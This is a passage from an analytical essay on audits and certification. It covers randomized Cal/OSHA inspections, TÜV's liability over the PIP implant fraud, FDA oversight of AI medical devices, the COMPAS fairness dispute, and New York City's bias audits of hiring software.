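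Buyers' incentives probably matter as much as the length of the reports. Many contracts require a report, so the purchasing department needs one on file before the deal can go ahead. An employee who reads it closely and objects will delay software that colleagues want. An employee who files a clean report has followed the procedure, even if a breach happens later. A buyer who wants to check can start by asking who signed the report, how the audit firm did in its last peer review, and whether the tests fit the supplier's business, which takes less time than reading 80 pages.

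## Health and safety: workplace inspections and medical devices

It is hard to find out whether companies with a SOC 2 report suffer fewer breaches. The evidence on workplace safety is better, because for ten years California's safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected.

### Random inspections in California

Simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is misleading. Inspectors tend to go where someone has been hurt or has complained, so the firms they visit have more injuries to begin with. Injury rates also tend to fall back after a bad year, which can make a useless inspection look effective. Inspections can also look harmful, because inspectors often tell firms to keep better records, which raises the number of recorded injuries. Levine (2012), testifying to a US House subcommittee, gave the example of very large factories in the late 1980s, whose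 reported injury rates more than doubled after the federal agency OSHA fined a few such plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, largely avoided these problems. From 1996 to 2006 the state agency, Cal/OSHA, picked workplaces at random within dangerous industries. The researchers identified 409 of these firms, each with a single site, and matched each one with an uninspected firm of similar size in the same industry and region. They took the number of injuries from workers' compensation insurance claims, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's incentives to record those. They then compared how the two groups changed:

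effect = (inspected after − inspected before) − (matched after − matched before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a recession.

Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, and the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others. The estimate for employment was fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.5 per cent to a rise of 5.8 per cent. The interval for sales was wider, from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so inspections could still have reduced sales by a fair amount.

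A review by the US Department of Labor rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate", because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its firms. They had to build their own comparison group, which may include firms that the agency picked but never inspected. Levine was therefore a little generous in calling the design the "gold standard". Still, a large error seems unlikely, because the two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections.

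These inspections are a good benchmark for software audits. The state decides whom to inspect, so a firm can't choose a lenient inspector, and researchers can count injuries in records that inspections don't distort. Even so, inspections prevented only about one injury in ten at the firms inspected, although the threat of a visit may have prevented others elsewhere. The study can't show how much of the effect depends on the state choosing the firms. Testing that would take an experiment that varied how auditors are chosen, like the one in India that randomly assigned pollution auditors.

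Levine was more doubtful about the evidence for OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers with good safety records. Members have far fewer injuries than their industry average, but they must have a below-average injury rate to join and stay. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Two years later some firms will have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those firms can join. The programme will then appear to have reduced its members' injuries and made them safer than their competitors, even though it had no effect. TRUSTe's seal had the opposite selection effect, because it attracted bad websites.

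### The PIP breast implants

In the EU, the maker of a medical device usually chooses and pays its own certifier. A low-risk device needs no outside check. For a riskier one, the maker has to hire a notified body, which is a certifier that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. If the device passes, the maker can put the CE marking on it and sell it throughout the EU. Most notified bodies are private companies, as Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. (The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies too.)

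Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. According to the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP asked TÜV to assess its quality system for designing, making and inspecting implants, and to examine the design dossier, which describes the product. TÜV was thus checking a process and documents, and had no general duty to open an implant and test the gel.

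Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some of the implants with industrial silicone, which was much cheaper than the approved medical gel. They kept many of these purchases out of the company's books and falsified invoices for the medical gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight TÜV visits between 1998 and 2008. TÜV announced each visit in advance and never physically inspected the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* counts 13 visits over the longer period from October 1997 to January 2010.

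The French medicines agency received information about possible problems in 2009, and an inspection in March 2010 uncovered the fraud. By then PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants, and Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims at 400,000, most of them in Latin America. PIP had used the two gels at random, so a woman could find out which one she had only by having her implants removed. PIP went bankrupt, and an appeal court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for offences that included defrauding TÜV.

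### What the courts expected of TÜV

PIP was bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany, asked for €40,000. A German appeal court held that TÜV owed her no duty, because the assessment existed to let PIP sell its products and TÜV wasn't acting in patients' interests.

Germany's highest civil court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017), which held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who use the devices. But it held that notified bodies had no general obligation to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the maker's business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Whether patients could claim damages was a matter for national law.

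The remaining dispute was therefore about what evidence TÜV had, and French courts disagreed for years. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. In a separate case in February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. The Paris court also held TÜV liable in May, but only for the period from September 2006.

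The Cour de cassation (2023) upheld TÜV's liability and rejected the Paris court's reasons for that starting date. PIP had hidden its purchases of industrial silicone, but TÜV's auditors had access to its records of the approved gel. Those records showed that PIP was buying too little for the number of implants it made, and that it bought none in 2004. If each implant contains, say, 300 grams of gel, a factory that makes 100,000 a year needs 30 tonnes. An auditor could have noticed the shortfall without testing any silicone. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that TÜV never audited PIP's business records. The French court's account is more damaging because it means the auditors had the relevant figures and didn't follow them up.

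The court also found that the auditors had noted large and repeated departures from the approved quality system, such as in sterilisation and the handling of complaints. They played these down in their reports, recommended that PIP keep its certificate and gradually grew closer to the company. TÜV's lawyer objected that PIP had committed the deception, while TÜV had only validated its industrial processes. That objection is fair for the first years of the fraud, since a dishonest company can prepare for an announced visit, but it is much weaker from 2004 onwards. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report two further rulings in 2024 that surprise or for-cause inspections could have exposed the defect.

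In 2017 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2017/745 to replace its old directive on medical devices. It required notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices or of the production on these visits. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, notified bodies also had to check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material matched the number of finished products. A lead auditor could generally audit the same manufacturer for no more than three years in a row.

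The regulation also tightened supervision of notified bodies. National authorities had to reassess them every year, and experts from the European Commission and other countries had to help assess a body before it was designated. These rules address the particular failures in the PIP case, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body.

### AI devices and the narrow claim

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of authorised AI-enabled devices reached 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three-quarters are for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). These authorisations are the strongest evidence against some critics' doubts that anyone can meaningfully certify a machine-learning system.

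It helps that the maker of a device has to state what the device is for. A program called Fibresolve, for instance, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without surgery. One can test this claim on patients whose diagnosis is already known, using two measures:

sensitivity = ill patients the program flags / all ill patients

specificity = healthy patients the program clears / all healthy patients

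"Healthy" here means only that the patient doesn't have this disease. If the program flags 180 of 200 ill patients, its sensitivity is 90 per cent. A maker can set the minimum acceptable figures before the test, and another team can repeat the test. Testing the program this way doesn't require understanding its internal workings, which may be as hard to understand as those of any other learned model.

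The FDA often demands weaker evidence than this, however. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the 903 devices on the list in August 2024 and found that 97 per cent had used the 510(k) route. This requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, but doesn't necessarily require tests on patients. Only 24 devices had gone through the stricter review needed when there is no close equivalent. Some 510(k) devices are equivalent to older ones that their makers have since recalled, which the rules allow.

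The FDA also differs from TÜV in that manufacturers can't go to a competitor instead. However, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that nearly half of the 903 devices were eligible for review by an FDA-accredited outside body.

### Approving updates in advance

A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its device, describing planned changes such as retraining the model. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

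The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and another version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for developing and testing each change, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The plan doesn't let the maker give the device a new purpose, replace the model however it likes, or let the software keep learning without supervision, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

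*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve used such a plan to update its diagnostic model. The FDA had authorised the plan along with the original device. The new version had to meet the same minimum sensitivity and specificity as the old one. No patient could appear in both the training data and the final test, because a model can do well on patients it was trained on but poorly on new ones. The developers also had to check that the new version was not inferior to the old one for subgroups of patients.

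This is a good way to keep a certificate up to date, and it could work outside medicine. But the developer has to know roughly what it will want to change, which is easier for a program with one task. Few device makers have used it so far. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

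A change control plan also doesn't address drift from outside causes, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or starting to treat an older population. Windecker and colleagues argue that AI devices therefore need continuous monitoring. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance discusses plans for such monitoring, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 FDA-authorised devices, or 6.3 per cent. Some devices were recalled more than once, and 109 of the 182 recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the figure for 510(k) devices in general, which suggests that the FDA's review is missing faults that show up quickly in use.

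Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. The result of Ren and colleagues is less clear. They counted 43 recalled devices among 903:

| Clinical study reported? | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The raw difference is large, but it shrank after adjustment for other features of the devices. A typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had an estimated 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the gap between them. Clinical testing probably helps, but these studies can't establish how much.

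Many recalls of AI-enabled devices may have little to do with AI. An AI-enabled scanner can have an electrical fault like any other scanner. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 12.1 per cent of the devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of the purely software ones. But hardware faults may simply be easier to notice. If a program misses one tumour in ten when its maker promised one in twenty, a single hospital may never see enough cases to find out. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so their figures may omit some faults that makers fixed.

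### Missing data on groups of patients

A device can perform well on average and still work badly for some patients. Checking for this requires results for each group, which makers often don't publish. Windecker and colleagues found information by sex for 28.7 per cent of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, and by age for 23.2 per cent. Reporting doesn't look much better for the 168 devices from 2024. Public summaries gave the patients' sex for 43.5 per cent of these devices and their race or ethnicity for 15.5 per cent.

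These figures make reporting look better than it is, because a maker can report how many women were in a test without reporting how well the device worked for them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of studies of radiology products, found that only 59 of the 366 studies that recorded patients' sex compared performance between men and women. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to compare groups.

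Publishing the numbers wouldn't be enough if the groups were small. The margin of error for a sensitivity s, measured on n ill patients, is roughly

2 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If a device shows a sensitivity of 90 per cent in a test on 200 ill patients, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. If 50 of those patients are women, the margin for women alone is more than 8 points, so the test could easily miss a real difference between the sexes. Unlike the choice of a fairness measure, this problem has a known solution, which is to recruit more patients from the smaller groups. That costs money, and the 510(k) route gives makers little reason to do it.

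### What FDA authorisation leaves open

Authorisation is a product certificate, and patients might reasonably take it to mean that a device improves their health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for all the AI devices on the FDA's list in December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and three had been studied for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. A program that finds more suspicious spots on lung scans may save lives or may mainly lead to more biopsies, and you can't tell which from its sensitivity.

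The FDA's record also covers only some kinds of AI. As of September 2026, it had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The developer of a chatbot that answers any medical question has no single claim to test on 200 patients with a known diagnosis.

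## Choosing a measure of fairness: the COMPAS dispute

Many American courts use software called COMPAS to predict which defendants will commit another crime. In 2016, journalists compared its predictions with records of who was later arrested and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. The software's developer disagreed. Their figures are compatible because the journalists and the developer used different measures of fairness.

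### What COMPAS predicts and how courts use it

Northpointe, now Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The software uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of a new offence from 1 to 10. Race isn't one of the inputs. The score reflects how people with similar histories behaved, so it isn't a forecast for one individual.

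Broward County in Florida mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Other courts also use them at sentencing. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reports that almost every US state uses risk assessment tools of some kind.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how a score can affect a sentence. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they weren't meant to determine whether someone goes to prison, but the judge cited them as one reason for ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe keeps its method secret. The Supreme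 Court upheld the sentence because the judge had independent reasons for it. According to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the court also said that warnings about the tool's limitations must accompany the scores. The ruling covers when judges may consider a score, but not how accurate or fair the score has to be.

### What each side measured

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who had a new arrest within two years. It treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

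| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had falsely flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants (45 per cent) as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants. Some critics thought a cut-off of 5 for higher risk was too low, but the gap in false alarms remains if only scores of 8 and above count as high risk.

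Northpointe replied that a high rating meant about the same risk for both groups, and ProPublica's own table supports this. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest. Chouldechova (2017) found in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the individual scores from 1 to 10 also meant roughly the same risk for both groups.

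ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who use the tool, and that things look different to defendants it wrongly classifies. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely a new arrest is, while a defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how likely the tool is to rate him dangerous anyway. Both answers use the same counts of 805 and 349 people, but divide them by different totals.

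Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that a mistake in how ProPublica put its data together had raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake affects the 63 and 59 per cent figures but barely changes the error rates on which ProPublica based its accusation.

### Why the measures conflict

Four quantities are enough to show why both sides could be right. For any group of defendants:

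- the base rate, p, is the share who have a new arrest
- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of those without a new arrest whom the tool flags as high risk
- the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those with a new arrest whom the tool fails to flag
- the positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest

In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. The PPV then fixes the number of false positives. If it is 0.6, for example, there are four false positives for every six correct flags. In general,

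false positives = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose two groups have the same PPV, 0.6, and the same FNR, 0.35. Group A has 600 people and group B has 1,000, and 300 people in each have a new arrest, so the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. In each group the tool flags 195 of those 300 people and wrongly flags another 130. Those 130 are drawn from 300 people without a new arrest in group A and from 700 in group B, so the false positive rates are 130/300, or about 0.43, and 130/700, or about 0.19.

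Chouldechova's theorem follows from this equation. If base rates differ between two groups, a tool with the same PPV in both can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them. The equation also shows that the conflict disappears if p is the same in both groups, or if prediction is perfect, since PPV is then 1 and there are no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that nobody has yet divided into high and low. They wanted a tool to meet three conditions:

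- of the people with a score of 70 per cent, 70 per cent in each group have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score (this is called calibration)
- people who will have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups
- people who won't have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups

A tool can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or it predicts perfectly, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. A tool that meets all three isn't necessarily useful, because if the base rates are equal, it can do so by giving everyone the same score.

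Neither proof depends on machine learning, and both apply equally to human judges. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that the psychologists Hunter and Schmidt described the conflict in 1976 while studying bias in tests.

A court could equalise the error rates if it accepted that a flag would be weaker evidence against a white defendant than against a Black one. Suppose both groups in Broward County had the error rates of ProPublica's whole sample, which were 32 per cent for false positives and 37 per cent for false negatives. With the base rates in the table, about 67 per cent of flagged Black defendants would be arrested again, compared with 56 per cent of flagged white defendants. Chouldechova thinks equalising the error rates may sometimes be the best option. A court could instead keep flags equally reliable and lower only the false positive rate for Black defendants,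 but she estimates that the tool would then miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend.

### Is there a neutral pass mark?

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that almost any set of risk scores is open to reasonable complaints of bias. If they are right, a certifier has to take sides. COMPAS would roughly pass a test of predictive value and fail a test of error rates, so the result would depend on who picks the test. A developer free to pick will choose a test its tool passes, much as Facebook's managers wrote the list of privacy controls that PwC checked.

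Some philosophers reply that the theorems are a problem only if fairness requires all of these measures to be equal. Long argues that it doesn't require equal false positive rates. He imagines a teacher with two classes. In the stronger class, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the weaker class, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both classes, one in five of the teacher's Bs should have been an A. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the stronger class, so 2 of the 20 A students wrongly get a B, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. The teacher gives 20 Bs in the weaker class, so 4 of the 10 A students wrongly get a B, a rate of 40 per cent. A misgraded student in the weaker class can complain about the mistake, but Long thinks the student has no reason to prefer the other class, where the teacher would have used the same standard.

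*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives an example in which even the base rates are equal. Everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and then goes at random into one of two rooms. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent, which is not unfair to either room. Suppose room A has twelve coins with a 75 per cent chance and eight with a 12.5 per cent chance, while room B has ten at 60 per cent and ten at 40 per cent. If the coins land as their labels predict, each room gets ten heads. But the false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, because room B's coins are harder to predict. Hedden considers eleven proposed measures and finds that this program can violate all of them except calibration.

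These examples show that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. They are weaker as a defence of COMPAS, because race can affect a person's criminal record, while the rooms have no effect on the coins. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, a Black defendant has a reason to wish he belonged to the other group, since the same behaviour might have led to fewer arrests. Hedden accepts this difference, but says the unfairness may lie in society or in how courts use the predictions rather than in the algorithm. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that calls for different fairness constraints for morally different kinds of prediction. Someone relying on a certificate probably cares more about whether using the tool is fair than about where the unfairness lies.

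Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks error rates are meaningful, but that any fairness measure is at best a diagnostic that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system. An auditor could therefore sensibly treat a large gap between groups as a reason to investigate, but this approach doesn't give a certifier a threshold for passing an algorithm.

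### Calibration, purpose and law

Calibration is the strongest candidate for a pass mark, since both Long and Hedden defend it. But a tool can be calibrated for one pair of groups and not for another. COMPAS was calibrated reasonably well by race but poorly by sex. In ProPublica's data, 61 per cent of the men it rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 48 per cent of the women it rated high risk. Northpointe sells a separate test for women, which Broward County didn't use. However, defendants may also object to a tool that takes sex into account, as Loomis did, unsuccessfully, in Wisconsin.

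A calibrated tool may also be a poor one. Long cites a study in which a model using only age and number of prior arrests predicted about as well as COMPAS.

Calibration doesn't tell a court what to do with a score either. In the simplest version of Long's analysis, a court should detain someone only if the risk is above

cost of wrongly detaining / (cost of wrongly detaining + cost of wrongly releasing)

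If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of 28 per cent, and a ratio above 15 gives about 6 per cent or less. Long adds that detaining someone needlessly may violate their rights, which is hard to quantify. He also thinks a higher threshold for Black defendants could be fair if detention harms them more, but not just because their base rate is different.

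A tool's purpose can narrow the choice of fairness measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses a hypothetical case in which officials use COMPAS to offer people helpful services rather than to decide who stays in prison. A false positive would then benefit the person, and Long points out that equalising false positive rates would make it harder for Black defendants to get help.

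Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a more general principle, that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm. To apply it, somebody still has to decide what justifies detention. The principle seems to favour equal error rates if only what a defendant would actually do can justify detention, and calibration if a high risk is enough.

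Legislators and regulators can choose the measure of fairness. In hiring, for example, the American four-fifths rule compares the share of applicants an employer selects from each group. Chouldechova accepts that equal proportions may be a legal requirement in employment, but finds them hard to justify as a goal when predicting crime.

### A new arrest is not the same as a new crime

All of these calculations use arrests, because nobody has a complete record of crimes. In 2015 the police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives may therefore have committed crimes that the police never solved.

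This matters most if the police catch people from one group more often. Suppose 40 per cent of former defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and the police catch three-quarters of them in the first but only half in the second. The arrest records will show reoffending rates of 30 and 20 per cent. A tool that predicts arrests accurately will rate people in the first neighbourhood as riskier, although they aren't. An auditor who checks the tool against the same records will find it well calibrated. Seeing inside the model wouldn't help, because the fault is in the records. An auditor of COMPAS has no independent way to check who reoffended, whereas a doctor can often confirm a diagnosis with another test.

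The evidence is also narrow. In *Efficiency vs. Equity*, Atkinson and Casagrande (2026) reviewed 56 studies of risk assessment in American criminal justice and found that 79 per cent concluded that AI does or can contribute to bias. They warn that this result relies heavily on a few real-world datasets, especially the one from Broward County.

### What an authority would have to settle

Limits on workers' exposure to dangerous substances are value judgements too. A limit on silica dust allows some risk of lung disease so that quarries and building sites can operate, and no measurement can show how much risk is acceptable. But once an authority has set the limit, an inspector only has to measure the dust in the air.

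An authority could do the same for risk scores. It would have to specify the fairness measure, the groups to compare, the outcome to count and the largest gap it would allow. Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* instead leaves the choice of measure to a system's designers, preferably in consultation with users and others. This approach is more flexible, but it lets developers choose a test they expect to pass.

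Fairness is harder to legislate for than workplace dust in one respect, because closing a gap on one measure of fairness can open a gap on another. Less dust is better for every worker's lungs, so the argument is mostly about how far to reduce it and what that will cost. With fairness, a legislature would have to tell some defendants that the measure on which they do badly doesn't count. A law that chose one measure would be hard to pass, but auditors could apply it, because ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which numbers should be equal, not about how to calculate them.

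## Mandatory bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City requires employers who use hiring software to have an outside auditor compare how often it selects men and women, and people of different races, and to publish the results. The law specifies this measure of fairness but doesn't set a limit for it, so employers can keep using the software whatever the results are.

### What Local Law 144 requires

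The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend job applicants or employees up for promotion. It doesn't cover spam filters, spreadsheets or software that searches a database for people who haven't applied.

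For the law to apply, the software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules reproduced in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A firm that gives the score and the interview equal weight can therefore be outside the law.

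An employer with a covered tool has to:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it
- publish a summary with the results for each group and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess

The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

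The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. But the employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor, and DCWP doesn't approve or register auditors.

### The impact ratio

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest one:

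impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

The men's ratio is 1. The auditor makes the same calculation for each race and for combinations such as Black women. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under what is called the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio is just at 0.8, and would be 0.78 if 39 had been selected. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

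An auditor can calculate the ratio from simple counts, without looking inside the model. The ratio doesn't account for which applicants could have done the job, so auditors can't use it to measure the error rates that ProPublica and Northpointe argued about.

New York doesn't apply the four-fifths rule or any other threshold. The city's own sample audit, for an imaginary tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. According to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*, the law doesn't require any specific action based on an audit's results. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and DCWP passes complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A low ratio could help someone bring a case under those laws, but nothing in Local Law 144 requires a case to follow.

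The ratio is also unstable for small groups. The sample audit includes only 12 Asian women, 3 of whom scored above the median for all applicants. If one more had, their ratio would have risen from 0.33 to 0.44.

The median is a questionable cutoff. When a tool gives scores, the city's rules count the share of each group above the median, even if the employer interviews only the few people at the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, women are selected at a third of the men's rate, but the required audit won't show this disparity.

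### Why a missing audit proves little

In the law's first months, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as job applicants would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports for 18 employers and notices for 13. Groves and colleagues counted only 19 audits in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

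Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 391 should have posted an audit. Some may not use hiring software at all. Others may have decided that their recruiters don't rely on the software's score enough for the law to apply. Two employers can therefore use the same program when only one needs an audit. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers may send notices by email.

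Some of the other explanations that Wright and colleagues list would be breaches. For example, an employer may never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and kept the results private. An outsider can't tell the lawful cases from the unlawful ones, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could give the plaintiff evidence. An employer with a bad result could withhold it, or give the software's score slightly less weight so that the law no longer applies.

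This may be why nearly all the ratios in the reports they found were above 0.8, or most hiring tools may simply do well on this measure. The published reports aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because employers had so much say over which results became public.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published up to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, because the city has no central register and some employers overwrote the old audit with the new one. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found 25 reports for 2023, but only 13 of these were followed by a new one in 2024.

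The reports covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of these companies use software to track applicants. The law may not cover some of that software, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. This can be consistent with the finding by Wright and colleagues that 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8. Their 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so even 4 per cent would mean about one low ratio per report on average.

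An audit that compares a dozen or more groups, some of them small, can easily produce one low ratio by chance, so the 53 per cent figure isn't the share of tools that discriminate. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59 per cent showed fewer clear patterns, and the disadvantaged group varied.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios inconsistently. The rules require them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of audits had at least one that did. Most of these audits came from a single auditor, whose method of combining data sometimes led it to use a different comparison group. Another audit excluded groups making up less than 2 per cent of applicants when choosing the comparison group, but still reported a ratio for one such group.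 The rules let auditors omit groups this small from the ratios altogether, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

### Pooled data and random scores

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. The rules allow an auditor to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The rules don't set a minimum for a contributing employer's share of the data.

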